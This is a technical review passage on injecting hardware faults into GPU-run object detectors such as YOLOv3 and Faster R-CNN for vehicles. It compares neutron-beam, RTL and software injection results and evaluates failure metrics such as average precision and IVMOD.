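Full RTL injection is feasible when the chip runs one small network and the experimenters own the chip's design. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues, 2026) injected 1,442,840 bit flips across 211,245 signals of a network that selects particle collisions in a physics experiment, and looked for stalls, delays and damaged data packets. A robot maker with its own accelerator could do the same for a small object detector, but a buyer of commercial GPUs has no RTL description to simulate.

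Replaying recorded errors in software is a faster compromise. Bolchini and colleagues flipped register bits with SASSIFI, an older relative of NVBitFI, and turned the resulting error patterns into models that a TensorFlow program can apply to a layer's output. On YOLOv3, the effects agreed with direct injection in about 99% of cases, and the campaign ran about six times faster than with SASSIFI, where a single run took more than 15 minutes. The 99% measures agreement with another instruction-level tool, so it doesn't cover faults that neither tool can produce.

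### Four networks in a neutron beam

A neutron beam strikes every part of the chip, including parts that software cannot reach. For their 2022 paper, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues exposed two NVIDIA GPUs at the ChipIR facility in the UK and at Los Alamos in the US. The older one, a Tesla K40, ran the detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet. The newer one, a Tesla V100, ran YOLOv3 in FP16 and FP32. An hour in the beam delivered about as many neutrons as 110,000 years at sea level. Even so, errors appeared in fewer than one execution in 1,000, so two independent faults in the same execution were very unlikely.

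The K40 ran both with and without ECC. The V100 ran only with ECC, because its main memory sits too close to the processor to be kept out of the beam. The table gives the share of silent corruptions that were critical. The figures listed for ResNet come from slides by Rech, one of the paper's authors, and their position on the slides suggests that they belong to ResNet.

| Network | Task | Critical share, ECC off | Critical share, ECC on |
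|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | detection | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | detection | 5% | 25% |
| ResNet | classification | 8% | 16% |
| YOLOv3, FP16 | detection | not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, FP32 | detection | not tested | 27% |

The researchers used a second beam experiment to explain why the share of critical errors rises when ECC is on. In it, the GPUs only multiplied matrices, the operation that makes up 70% to 86% of the work in these networks. One neutron usually corrupted several elements of the result: part of a row or column, a rectangular block, or scattered positions. Memory faults, which ECC corrects, mostly corrupted single elements or parts of a row or column. The blocks came from faults in thread scheduling and execution, which ECC does not correct. With ECC on, blocks therefore made up more of the remaining errors, and they are the errors most likely to change a detection.

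The 61% is the share of YOLOv1's silent corruptions that were critical with ECC on, so it can't be used to calculate how often a vehicle would meet a critical error. The paper's rates are also puzzling. It states that YOLOv1 had 21% fewer silent corruptions with ECC on. If 1,000 corruptions without ECC include 80 critical ones, then 790 with ECC would include 482, a sixfold increase that the explanation above does not account for. If the paper means that ECC reduced corruptions *to* 21% of their original number, the number of critical ones would rise only from 80 to 128. Under either reading, ECC did not reduce YOLOv1's critical errors, as the researchers conclude.

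ResNet and Faster R-CNN had silent corruptions more than ten times as often as the YOLO models. On these figures, ResNet would have changed its label more often per hour than YOLOv1 changed its detections, even though a smaller share of ResNet's corruptions was critical. But the networks ran on different software frameworks and needed different amounts of computation, so the beam data cannot isolate the effect of the task, detection or classification, on these rates.

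Crashes and hangs were more frequent than silent corruptions in every configuration. PyTorchALFI would not record crashes or hangs, because it changes numbers in a program that keeps running.

### What single-bit flips leave out

The researchers used the beam as a reference for testing injected faults. They ran YOLOv3 on the V100 with a modified NVBitFI and injected 2,000 faults for each of four fault models. The first flipped one bit in the result of one instruction. The second replaced that result with a random value. The other two changed a result in all 32 threads of a warp, one to random values and the other to zero.

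| Injected fault | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in one thread | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Random value in one thread | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Zero in all 32 threads | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| Random values in all 32 threads | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four combined | 27.6% | 25.7% |

The paper describes the percentages for random values as critical errors and the others as the share of injected faults that changed the output, so the rows are only roughly comparable. It reports that critical errors were 8.66 times as frequent with the mixed faults as with single-bit flips in FP32, and 3.53 times as frequent in FP16. Its other figures imply critical error rates under the mixture of about 27% in FP32 and 24% in FP16, close to the 27% and 21% in the beam. The researchers conclude that injecting single-bit flips into instruction results is unrealistic for a GPU and underestimates the danger.

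The direction of this result is convincing, because the beam and the 2021 simulation both showed single faults spreading over many values. The factor of 8.66 is less certain, for three reasons. The beam percentages are shares of silent corruptions, but the injection percentages appear to be shares of all injected faults, many of which had no effect. The mixture contained equal numbers of the four faults, and nobody knows whether they occur equally often in nature. Finally, the researchers injected faults only on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam, and those images may be unusually sensitive.

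The random values are also a problem because about 43% of 32-bit patterns represent a number larger than a million in magnitude, infinity or NaN. In the 2021 simulation by largely the same group, fewer than 0.05% of the corrupted results differed from the correct one by more than a factor of 100. Those results support corrupting a whole warp, but not with random values. The mixture may therefore match the beam results partly because faults that are too harsh offset others that are too mild.

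Multiplying a PyTorchALFI result by 8.66 would not correct it, because that factor compares two kinds of instruction fault, and a flip in a layer's finished output is neither of them.

### Permanent faults in a data-centre GPU

The most detailed evidence on what a damaged GPU writes to memory comes from a gate-level study by Tung and colleagues, published in May 2026. They simulated a cut-down version of a current NVIDIA data-centre GPU with two streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the large blocks of cores that make up such a chip. In each simulation they fixed one signal at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs and compared the memory afterwards with that of a fault-free run. The programs added and multiplied numbers or matrices in various formats. In more than three million simulator hours, they found about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, which together contained some 600 million wrong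 values.

Of these wrong values, 50.68% were zeros. Another 48.31% were ordinary numbers with one or more flipped bits, and the remaining 1.01% were NaN or infinity. Among the ordinary numbers, single-bit flips never made up more than 40%. Flips became less likely from the lowest bit to the highest, and the exponent bits flipped least. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the exponent logic being simpler than the mantissa logic, which leaves fewer places for a fault.

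The type of error depended on where the fault occurred. Faults in the control logic mostly produced zeros and often corrupted 20% to 75% of an SM's output. Each fault in the arithmetic units affected fewer values, but these units occupy most of the chip, so most faults occur there. Wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth address, because neighbouring threads share circuits.

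Tung and colleagues propose a software injector based on these statistics. It would divide a layer's output into chunks that match the warps, then draw an outcome for the values in each chunk: zero, NaN, infinity, or several flipped bits, chosen using the measured probability for each position. This would take about as much compute as a PyTorchALFI campaign, but they do not test it on a detector.

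### Are exponent flips still worth injecting?

Most of the ghost objects described so far came from flips in the highest exponent bits. If real faults seldom affect those bits, injection campaigns that target them may produce errors that are rare in practice.

Exponent flips are realistic faults for weights and activations in unprotected memory, because a neutron is as likely to strike the memory cell for bit 30 as the one for bit 0. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues treat bit flips as accurate for memory faults, and left memories out of their 2021 simulation for that reason. A campaign on stored weights can therefore include exponent flips, provided it counts them as only a few of the 32 bits in each weight.

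Single bit flips are a poor model of faults in the arithmetic, according to the evidence. In both the 2021 simulation of transient faults and the 2026 simulation of permanent ones, which used very different chips, extreme values were rare and errors often spread over many threads. A campaign meant to represent faulty multipliers or schedulers should include zeros, errors in several bits, and groups of neighbouring wrong values. If it flips only bit 30 in one neuron at a time, it will probably report too many images full of high-confidence detections of objects that aren't there, and it will not test what happens when part of a feature map becomes zero.

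Setting values to zero can harm a detector's output, even though ReLU routinely produces zeros inside a network. In the YOLOv3 experiment above, setting a whole warp to zero had little more effect than flipping one bit in FP32, but zeros over a larger area could erase the features of a pedestrian. In YOLOv3's last layer, zeros could even create ghosts, because the logistic function turns a raw objectness score of 0 into a confidence of 0.5. For a patch of sky with a raw score of −10, the confidence would rise from 0.00005 to 0.5. If its raw class scores also became 0, the product of objectness and class score would be 0.25, enough to pass a low threshold. This example is derived from YOLOv3's formulas, not from an observed failure.

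The gate-level study's percentages have limits when applied to a vehicle. Tung and colleagues modelled a data-centre GPU, and an automotive chip may divide its area differently between control logic and arithmetic. Their test programs were short and used mostly generated number sequences, whereas a detector's feature maps contain many small and repeated values. The percentages also count wrong values rather than faults, so one control fault that blanks half an SM counts as much as thousands of faults that each corrupt a few numbers.

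Many of the zeros may also come from the test setup. The output memory contained zeros before each program started, and those zeros stayed when a fault stopped a calculation. Detectors often reuse memory from one layer or image to the next, so a skipped calculation could leave old numbers behind, perhaps part of the previous image's feature map. If so, the faults that produced zeros in the study would produce plausible but outdated features in a detector, and a campaign might need to inject outdated values as well as zeros.

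All the faults in the study were permanent. Saxena gives rates, before any protection, of hundreds of permanent faults and tens of thousands of transient ones per billion hours of operation. Permanent faults are rarer, but they can affect every image until someone finds them, so a campaign for a vehicle needs to inject both kinds.

### Faults in the picture instead of the computation

Some papers also use "fault injection" for experiments in which the processor works correctly but the input image is degraded, for example by a cracked lens, a dead pixel or fog. These experiments compare the detector's output with its output on a clean image, whereas hardware fault experiments compare it with the output of the same network on the same image without the fault. The two kinds of experiment therefore measure different effects, even when both report missed objects.

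*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit for corrupting sensor data. It has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for LiDAR (laser distance sensors) and 26 for radar, each with four levels of severity. The routines can corrupt a run of consecutive frames and label each frame with the fault's severity and category (hardware, environmental, calibration, software or combined). The paper illustrates the routines on recorded driving data but does not measure how detectors respond.

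The division also matters for the safety case. Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. Fog, rain and glare belong to ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. A broken pixel and a flipped weight therefore fall under the same standard, although they need different injection tools.

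*Hardware-Aware Characterization of Edge AI Inference under LLM-Driven Fault Injection* (Pasandideh, Azarafza and Rettberg, 2026) tested three recent detectors, YOLOv10s, YOLOv11s and YOLO2026n, on photographs altered to show faults. A language model wrote descriptions of faults such as motion blur, ice on the lens or a dark tunnel, and an image generator edited photographs from a small warehouse robot to match. Despite its title, the study corrupted no bits in the hardware. The detectors ran on a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. On average they kept between 89.1% and 92.4% of the objects they had detected in the baseline, with YOLO2026n keeping the most. On the worst set of pictures, they kept about 70%.

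These figures count only the original objects that were still detected, so a detector that found them all and also reported ten that weren't there would still score 100%. The image generator may also have changed or removed some objects while adding the fog, in which case the detector was right not to report them. Because the robot always followed its line in the same direction, the cameras recorded the objects from much the same angle. The study is useful as a test of new YOLO models under poor visibility, but it offers no evidence that they tolerate hardware faults better than YOLOv3.

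A hardware fault can also corrupt the image after it leaves the camera. Saxena injected permanent faults into the input image batches of object detection networks, and fewer than 1.8% led to silent corruption. A low rate is plausible if the pixels are 8-bit integers, because flipping the top bit changes a pixel's brightness by 128 of 255 levels, which is no worse than a dead pixel. After the software converts the pixels to FP32, a bit flip can change a pixel's value to about 10^38.

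Poor visibility could also make a detector more sensitive to faults in the computation. If YOLOv3 gives a pedestrian a raw score of 3, a fault has to lower the score by more than 3 to bring the confidence below 0.5. If fog has already reduced the score to 1, a drop of just over 1 is enough. A fault-injection campaign that uses only clear daylight images would miss such cases, so the image set should also include fog, rain and darkness.

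## Deciding what counts as a failure

A fault-injection campaign produces thousands of pairs of outputs, each with one output from a fault-free run and one from a run with the fault. To calculate a failure rate, the experimenter needs a rule for which pairs count as failures. The choice of rule matters a lot for a detector, because the same outputs can look severe under one measure and harmless under another.

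### Criteria for a single label

Li (2017) defined four kinds of silent data corruption (SDC) for image classifiers, all relative to the fault-free run on the same picture:

- SDC-1: the top label is different.
- SDC-5: the new top label was not among the five highest-ranked labels of the fault-free run.
- SDC-10%: the confidence of the top label differs by more than 10% from its fault-free value.
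- SDC-20%: the same, with a limit of 20%.

Suppose the fault-free ranking begins with truck, van, bus, car and tractor. A fault that puts "bus" on top causes an SDC-1 but not an SDC-5. A fault that puts "bird" on top causes both, and a self-driving car that mistakes a truck for a bird may not brake. SDC-5 depends on where the new top label ranked before the fault, so the right label can drop to seventh place without causing one. It is easy to confuse with top-5 accuracy, which is the share of pictures whose right label is among the network's five best guesses.

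Li found that the four criteria gave similar failure rates for three networks with 1,000 classes. With so many classes, a wrong top label usually comes from outside the original top five, and the confidence usually changes by more than 20%. The rates differed in a network with ten classes, because the new label was often in the original top five. Li used SDC-1 for the rest of the analysis.

None of these criteria works for a list of boxes. Suppose a detector finds a parked van with a confidence of 0.97, a pedestrian with 0.92 and a cyclist with 0.85. A fault deletes the pedestrian's box and lowers the cyclist's confidence to 0.70. The van still has the highest score, so SDC-1 applied to the top box would show no failure. SDC-5 has no meaning here because the boxes mark separate objects, not competing guesses about one object. The cyclist's confidence has fallen by 18%, which would count as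 an SDC-10%, but the pedestrian no longer has a confidence to compare. Counting every difference between the two lists as a failure would be too strict, because it would include a box that moved by a hundredth of a pixel.

A failure criterion for detectors must therefore specify how to pair up boxes and which differences matter. Researchers have made these choices differently, and Qutub and colleagues complain that this makes published results hard to compare. The problem still shows in the retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. Their table of later studies lists a numerical error probability for every classifier, but only "very low" for a detector from NVIDIA's DriveWorks software.

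### How average precision works

Average precision (AP) combines two quantities. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found:

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Qutub and colleagues describe how evaluation software such as COCO's turns them into a score:

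1. It collects all detections and all labelled objects of one class, from every image in the dataset.
2. It sorts the detections by confidence.
3. Starting with the most confident detection, it matches each one to a labelled object that it overlaps sufficiently. A detection without a match is a false positive.
4. After each detection, it computes the precision and recall so far. Plotted against each other, these values form the precision-recall curve.
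5. It interpolates the curve and computes the area under it, which is the AP for that class.
6. It averages the results over all classes.

Interpolation usually replaces the precision at each recall with the highest precision at that recall or higher. For example, a detector might make three detections in a scene with two pedestrians, and these might be correct, false and correct, from most to least confident. Precision is then 1 after the first detection, 0.5 after the second and 0.67 after the third, while recall is 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The interpolated precision is 1 for the first half of the recall axis and 0.67 for the second half, so AP is 0.83.

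### Two ways average precision can mislead

Consider 100 images with one pedestrian each, all correctly detected with a confidence of 0.9. AP is 1.0. A fault now adds 100 "pedestrian" ghosts with a confidence of 0.99 to one image and leaves the other 99 images alone. The ghosts all go to the top of the sorted list. By the time the software reaches the last real pedestrian, it has counted 100 true positives and 100 false positives, and the precision is 0.5. It was lower at every earlier point, so interpolation gives 0.5 along the whole curve and AP falls to 0.5. Half the score is gone, though only 1% of the images are corrupted. (Without interpolation, AP would be 0.31.)

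Suppose instead that faults add one ghost with a confidence of 0.1 to every image. The software finds all 100 pedestrians before it reaches the first ghost, so precision is 1 up to full recall. AP stays at 1.0 although every image is corrupted. Syed and colleagues cite such low-confidence ghosts as their reason for not relying on AP alone.

Qutub and colleagues showed both effects with randomly generated detections and then saw similar distortions in real detectors. YOLOv3 lost much of its AP because of a few badly corrupted images, while Faster R-CNN lost almost none even though faults erased many of its correct detections.

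AP also depends on the order of the confidences, not their values. If a fault halved every confidence in the example from 0.9 to 0.45, neither their order nor AP would change. But a vehicle that ignores detections below 0.5 would miss every pedestrian.

Averaging over classes causes a different distortion. Suppose a detector finds everything in a dataset of 990 cars and 10 cyclists. If faults make it miss five cyclists, the AP for cyclists falls to 0.5 and the average over both classes to 0.75. If they make it miss five cars instead, the average stays above 0.99. A safety engineer may well want a missed cyclist to count more than a missed car, but here it counts more because cyclists are rare in the dataset, not because of the danger to them.

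AP is still useful for measuring how much accuracy a detector loses over a whole dataset, for example when a stuck weight makes detection slightly worse on every image. But it is a poor estimate of how often a fault corrupts the detector's output for an image.

### Counting corrupted images with IVMOD

Qutub and colleagues proposed the Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection (IVMOD) to measure how often faults change a detector's errors. For each image, they count false positives and missed objects separately in the fault-free and faulty runs, then check whether either count differs between the runs.

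To count false positives and missed objects, they first pair detections with labelled objects. Each possible pair gets a penalty based on how well the two boxes overlap, measured by intersection over union (IoU). If the IoU is below 0.5 or the classes differ, the pair gets the maximum penalty. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total penalty. Detections left without an acceptable match count as false positives, and labelled objects left without one count as missed.

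This matching ignores confidence, which matters in crowds. Suppose two pedestrians, Anna and Ben, each fill a box 40 pixels wide, and Ben stands 22 pixels right of Anna. The detector produces one box 7 pixels left of Anna's position and another 10 pixels right of it.

| | IoU with Anna | IoU with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Right box | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The Hungarian algorithm matches the left box to Anna and the right box to Ben, so both count as detected. The AP procedure matches boxes in order of confidence, highest first. If the left box has the higher confidence, the result is the same. If the right box does, it is matched to Anna, whom it overlaps more than Ben, and only Ben remains for the left box, which barely overlaps him. This counts as one false positive and one missed pedestrian. A fault that only swapped the order of the two confidences, say 0.91 and 0.90,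 would therefore look like a missed pedestrian.

With N the number of inferences, the two parts of IVMOD are

IVMOD_SDC = (1/N) · Σ [ (FP_orig ≠ FP_corr or FN_orig ≠ FN_corr) and no infinity or NaN ],

IVMOD_DUE = (1/N) · Σ [ infinity or NaN ].

The sums run over all inferences, and each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. "Orig" refers to the fault-free run and "corr" to the corrupted one. True positives do not appear because the number of labelled objects is fixed, so every lost true positive is also a new missed object.

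IVMOD_SDC is 1% in the example with 100 ghosts in one image, and 100% in the example with one faint ghost in every image. The 100% figure assumes that the detector outputs boxes with a confidence of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, those ghosts would not appear in the output, and IVMOD_SDC would be 0%. IVMOD gives every box above the threshold equal weight, so an analyst should use the threshold of the deployed system.

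Syed and colleagues combine silent and detected errors into one rate, IVMOD_fd, for "faulty detections". Suppose that out of 1,000 inferences, 14 have changed counts and 5 contain infinity or NaN, with 2 in both groups. Then IVMOD_fd is 1.7%. The formulas above give 1.2% for IVMOD_SDC and 0.5% for IVMOD_DUE. Syed and colleagues' formula for silent errors omits the condition "no infinity or NaN", so it would give 1.4% for IVMOD_SDC from the same outputs.

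Their rates cover only flips in the nine sign and exponent bits. If mantissa flips never matter, a rate of 3.2% therefore corresponds to 0.9% for flips spread evenly over all 32 bits.

Whether to combine the two kinds of error depends on the vehicle's software. If the software checks for infinity and NaN and can repeat the inference, a detected error delays the result. Without such a check, nobody notices the error, and IVMOD_fd is the better estimate of how often the vehicle receives bad data.

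### What a changed count can hide

An image with one extra box on the horizon and an image with a thousand extra boxes each add 1 to the sum in IVMOD_SDC. Qutub and colleagues say that IVMOD should therefore always be reported with measures of severity.

A fault can also improve a detector's output. If the fault-free detector puts a "person" box on an advertising poster and the fault removes it, false positives fall from one to zero, and this change counts as corruption. Qutub and colleagues accept this because it made little difference to their results. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* avoids it by counting only increases in false positives or missed objects.

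Neither version detects a fault that replaces one error with another of the same kind. Suppose the fault-free detector finds the pedestrian and misses the cyclist, while the faulty one does the reverse. Both runs have one missed object and no false positives, so IVMOD records no corruption, even though a vehicle could hit the pedestrian. It also records none when a false box moves from the poster into the vehicle's lane. An analyst who has saved the boxes from both runs can find such cases by checking whether any labelled object lost its match after the fault, and by comparing the positions of the false boxes in the two runs.

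### Measuring how badly an image is damaged

Qutub and colleagues use four main measures of severity. Two are based on the counts:

ΔFP = FP_corr − FP_orig,

ΔFN_n = (TP_orig − TP_corr) / TP_orig.

ΔFP is the number of added false positives, and ΔFN_n is the share of true detections lost. The other two metrics compare the areas that boxes cover. The wrongly occupied area is the number of pixels covered only in the faulty run, divided by the number of pixels in the image. The wrongly vacated area is the number of pixels covered only in the fault-free run, divided by the total number covered in the fault-free run.

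In a hypothetical image of 416 by 416 pixels, a pedestrian's box covers 4,000 pixels, a cyclist's 6,000 and a van's 10,000, without overlap. A fault deletes the pedestrian's box and adds five false boxes of 800 pixels each on empty road. Then ΔFP is 5 and ΔFN_n is 33%. The wrongly occupied area is 4,000 of the image's 173,056 pixels, or 2.3%, and the wrongly vacated area is 4,000 of the 20,000 pixels in the original boxes, or 20%.

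Area is measured because a vehicle plans its route through free space. A hundred ghosts stacked on top of each other may block less of the road than one large ghost. But a very large ghost distorts the vacated area. If one ghost fills the whole picture and all three real objects vanish, ΔFN_n is 100% but the vacated area is zero, since every pixel is still inside a box. ΔFN_n and the vacated area therefore need to be read together.

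Qutub and colleagues also report the average size and confidence of the boxes before and after the fault. They average all the severity measures only over images where the fault corrupted the output. For example, if IVMOD_SDC is 2% and the average ΔFP is 50, the average over all inferences is one added false positive.

An average can also hide very uneven damage. If nine images have one ghost each and a tenth has 991, the average ΔFP is 100 but the median is 1. Publishing the full distribution would let readers see both the typical case and the extreme one.

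### Grading failures by their consequences

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used a simpler distinction in their neutron-beam tests, between critical and tolerable corruption. It works well for counting the silent corruptions that deserve attention, but it puts a single low-confidence false detection in the same category as a completely wrong set of detections.

An earlier paper has a finer scale. Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018), in *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, treated the fault-free boxes as the correct answer, computed precision and recall for each corrupted output, and sorted the results into three groups:

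| Impact | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Minor | 100% | at least 90%, but below 100% |
| Major | below 100%, or | below 90% |

A single missed pedestrian is therefore always a major failure, while a few ghost detections may be minor. The stated reason is that a ghost usually causes an unnecessary stop, whereas a missed pedestrian can lead to injury or death. That is fair for a slow warehouse robot, but on a motorway an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision. Qutub and colleagues treat both kinds of error as potentially dangerous.

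Grading corruptions by their impact considerably changed the results for HOG, an older pedestrian detector that the study tested by writing random values into program variables. In HOG's final classification step, 0.96% of the injected faults had a major impact and 6.79% had a minor one. Roughly two-thirds of the silent corruptions had no impact on the detections, so counting every corrupted output as a failure would have made this step look far more dangerous.

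Precision depends on how many objects are in the image, so the 90% limit can class one ghost as a major failure and five ghosts as a minor one. With three pedestrians, one ghost lowers precision to 75%, while with 50 pedestrians, five ghosts lower it only to 91%. In an image without pedestrians, a single ghost makes precision 0%, and recall is undefined because its denominator is zero.

The matching is also looser than in IVMOD. A box counts as correct if it overlaps any fault-free box with an IoU of at least 0.5, even if another box already matches that one. Ten nearly identical boxes around one pedestrian could therefore all count as true positives. If a fault left only one box for two pedestrians, recall would still be 100% as long as that box overlapped both of their fault-free boxes enough. A campaign that uses this scale should require one-to-one matches.

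Precision and recall should also be calculated separately for each image. Pooling the counts across all images brings back the main flaw of AP, since one image with many false detections can outweigh hundreds whose detections were unaffected. Qutub and colleagues criticise an earlier YOLOv3 study for pooling its counts.

### Weighing objects by their relevance

None of these measures distinguishes a pedestrian on the crossing ahead from a van parked in a distant side street. Saxena makes this distinction in his slides on vehicle dependability, where he says accuracy matters 100% for traffic lights and for objects in and around the planned path, and 0% for distant objects outside it. The slide covers detection accuracy and software errors, and gives no formula for fault injection.

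An analyst could build a weighted score by giving each labelled object a weight between 0 and 1, then adding up the weights of the objects that a fault makes the detector miss. Ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there, could be weighted by position. For example, if a pedestrian in the image has a weight of 1 and a van has a weight of 0, missing the pedestrian would add 1 to the score and missing the van would add nothing.

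The weights are hard to choose. The planned path depends on the detections, so a ghost may divert the vehicle towards an object that had a weight of 0. The weights should at least come from the fault-free path, because otherwise the fault would change the weights used to measure its effect. A pedestrian on the pavement is also off the path until she steps into the road. Publishing unweighted results next to the relevance-weighted ones would be safer, so that a weight of 0 can't hide a failure.

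### Fault-free output or ground truth

Ground truth means the boxes that human annotators drew around the objects in an image. Qutub and colleagues use it to count the errors in the faulty and fault-free runs, and then compare the two runs. Their area measures compare the boxes from the two runs directly, without the ground truth.

In *ERODE* (2023), Valpreda, Palumbo and colleagues also used the fault-free output as their baseline when they tested a protection for the detector EfficientDet D0 on street scenes. This baseline needs no labels, so an engineer can use footage from any recorded drive. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues chose the same baseline in 2018 because they wanted to know how detectors react to faults, not how good the detectors are.

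The drawback is that the fault-free detector's mistakes count as correct. The table shows how each method treats four possible effects of a fault, assuming nothing else in the image changes.

| Effect of the fault | Fault-free output as the correct answer | IVMOD | IVMOD, increases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector loses a real pedestrian | missed object | corruption | corruption |
| A false "person" box on a poster disappears | missed object | corruption | no corruption |
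| The detector finds a cyclist it had missed | false positive | corruption | no corruption |
| A "car" appears on empty road | false positive | corruption | corruption |

Using the fault-free detector's output as the baseline can also distort a test of a protection method. If the method led the detector to find a real cyclist that the fault-free detector had missed, the test would count that detection as a false positive.

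The same shifted box can count as a failure against one reference and not against the other. In the earlier IoU example, the fault-free box sat 10 pixels to the right of the pedestrian, and a fault moved it another 10 pixels, so that it no longer matched the pedestrian. Its IoU with the fault-free box is still 0.6, so it isn't a failure against that reference. If the fault instead moves the box 20 pixels to the left, it ends up 10 pixels to the left of the pedestrian and matches with an IoU of 0.6. Its IoU with the fault-free box is then only 0.33, so it is a failure against that reference.

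For a safety analysis, ground-truth labels, where they exist, are a better reference than the fault-free output, because the risk of a collision depends on how well the detector finds real objects such as pedestrians. The fault-free run is still needed to show which errors the fault caused. Without labels, the fault-free output is a reasonable substitute if the detector is accurate on the images being tested.

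### Shifted boxes and changed confidence

Under an IoU threshold of 0.5, a small shift can count as a failure while a larger one does not. A predicted box shifted 13 pixels sideways from a 40-pixel-wide pedestrian has an IoU of 0.51. If a fault moves it one pixel further, the IoU drops to 0.48 and the box no longer matches. A fault can move a perfectly placed box 13 pixels without changing the counts.

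Some errors within the limit could be dangerous. Suppose a vehicle estimates the distance to a pedestrian from the height of the box, since someone twice as far away looks half as tall. If the original box fitted the pedestrian perfectly, a fault that halves only the height leaves an IoU of 0.5. The box still counts as a match, but the vehicle would place a pedestrian 20 metres away at 40 metres.

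Whether a shifted box should count as a failure depends on what the next component does with it. If that component only detects whether someone is ahead, an IoU limit of 0.5 may be enough. If it computes distances or speeds, the results should also include how far the boxes moved, or a second count with a stricter limit such as 0.75.

When a detector labels a car as a truck, the error normally counts as both a false positive and a missed object, but Qutub and colleagues let the analyst treat related classes as equivalent or ignore classes altogether. They reason that a vehicle can still operate in a limited way if it can locate an object but not identify it.

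A change in confidence matters if it crosses the threshold, because the box then appears or disappears. A fall from 0.92 to 0.60 has no effect in a system that only checks whether confidence is above 0.5. But if a later component gives more weight to confident detections, the same fall could change the vehicle's decision. Li's SDC-10% criterion then becomes useful again, applied to each matched pair of boxes. It should apply only to boxes above the threshold, because otherwise a background box that rises from 0.05 to 0.06, a change of 20%, would count as a failure.

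### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Did the fault change a classifier's label? | SDC-1 | how dangerous the new label is |
| How much accuracy does the detector lose over a dataset? | average precision against ground truth | how the errors are spread over images; low-confidence ghosts |
| In what share of inferences does the fault silently change the number of errors? | IVMOD_SDC | the size of the damage; exchanges of one error for another |
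| In what share does the fault add errors? | IVMOD_SDC, counting only increases | the size of the damage; exchanges of one error for another |
| How often would a check for infinity and NaN raise an alarm? | IVMOD_DUE | whether the boxes were wrong |
| How many ghosts appear, and what share of true detections disappears? | ΔFP and ΔFN_n | where in the image this happens |
| How much space is wrongly blocked or wrongly free? | occupied and vacated area | missed objects underneath large ghosts |
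| Did the detections change, if there are no labels? | precision and recall per image against the fault-free run | mistakes the detector makes without a fault |
| Did the fault affect objects that matter for driving? | misses and ghosts weighted by relevance | failures on objects with a weight of 0 |
| Did the boxes stay accurate enough to estimate distance? | shift of each matched box, or a stricter IoU limit | objects that vanished and have no matching box |

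## What injected faults have done to different detectors

Qutub and colleagues applied IVMOD and their severity measures to the detectors YOLOv3 (2018), RetinaNet (2017) and Faster R-CNN (2015). They used 1,000 images each from COCO and two driving datasets, KITTI and Lyft. In every inference they flipped one random bit of an FP32 neuron or weight. They made 50,000 neuron flips and 50,000 weight flips.

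### One flipped bit in three detectors

Most flips changed neither the number of false positives nor the number of missed objects. Neuron faults silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of inferences, depending on the detector and dataset, and weight faults corrupted 1.5% to 4.2%. About another 0.9% of the neuron faults in YOLOv3 produced infinity or NaN. That share was at most about 0.1% for neuron faults in the other two detectors and for weight faults in all three.

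The detectors differ much more in what a corrupted image looks like. The table gives averages over the images with silent corruption only.

| Detector and dataset | Ghosts added, neuron faults | Ghosts added, weight faults | True detections lost, neuron faults | True detections lost, weight faults | Mean confidence before and after a neuron fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 | 198 | 42.2% | 23.3% | 0.52, 0.99 |
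| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 | 59 | 41.3% | 21.7% | 0.51, 0.99 |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 | 145 | 46.6% | 21.3% | 0.65, 0.99 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 | 7 | 16.1% | 4.0% | 0.11, 0.79 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 | 0 | 25.3% | 9.6% | 0.73, 0.73 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 29.6% | 0.89, 0.90 |

Under injected faults, YOLOv3 reports many nonexistent objects with high confidence and misses many of the objects it had found before. Faster R-CNN adds no false detections on average, and its remaining detections have about the same confidence as before, but it loses between a tenth and a third of the true ones. Its output shows no sign of a problem, whereas 300 objects with a confidence of 0.99 would look suspicious.

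More ghosts don't necessarily cover more of the image. With neuron faults, YOLOv3 produced 333 ghosts per corrupted COCO image, which wrongly occupied 37% of the picture. On KITTI it produced only 36, but they occupied 63%, because the average box grew from 2,300 to 34,500 pixels. On COCO the average box shrank, partly because many boxes had zero width or height. Few ghosts were real detections with only the label or only the position wrong. YOLOv3 had at most about three of these per image on average, and the other two detectors had none.

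RetinaNet's fault-free detections had a mean confidence of only 0.11, so its output evidently included many boxes that a vehicle would ignore. Some of its corrupted images may have gained or lost only such boxes, so its results warrant some caution. Qutub and colleagues took each detector's thresholds from its original publication, which is reasonable but means the three detectors did not run under equal conditions.

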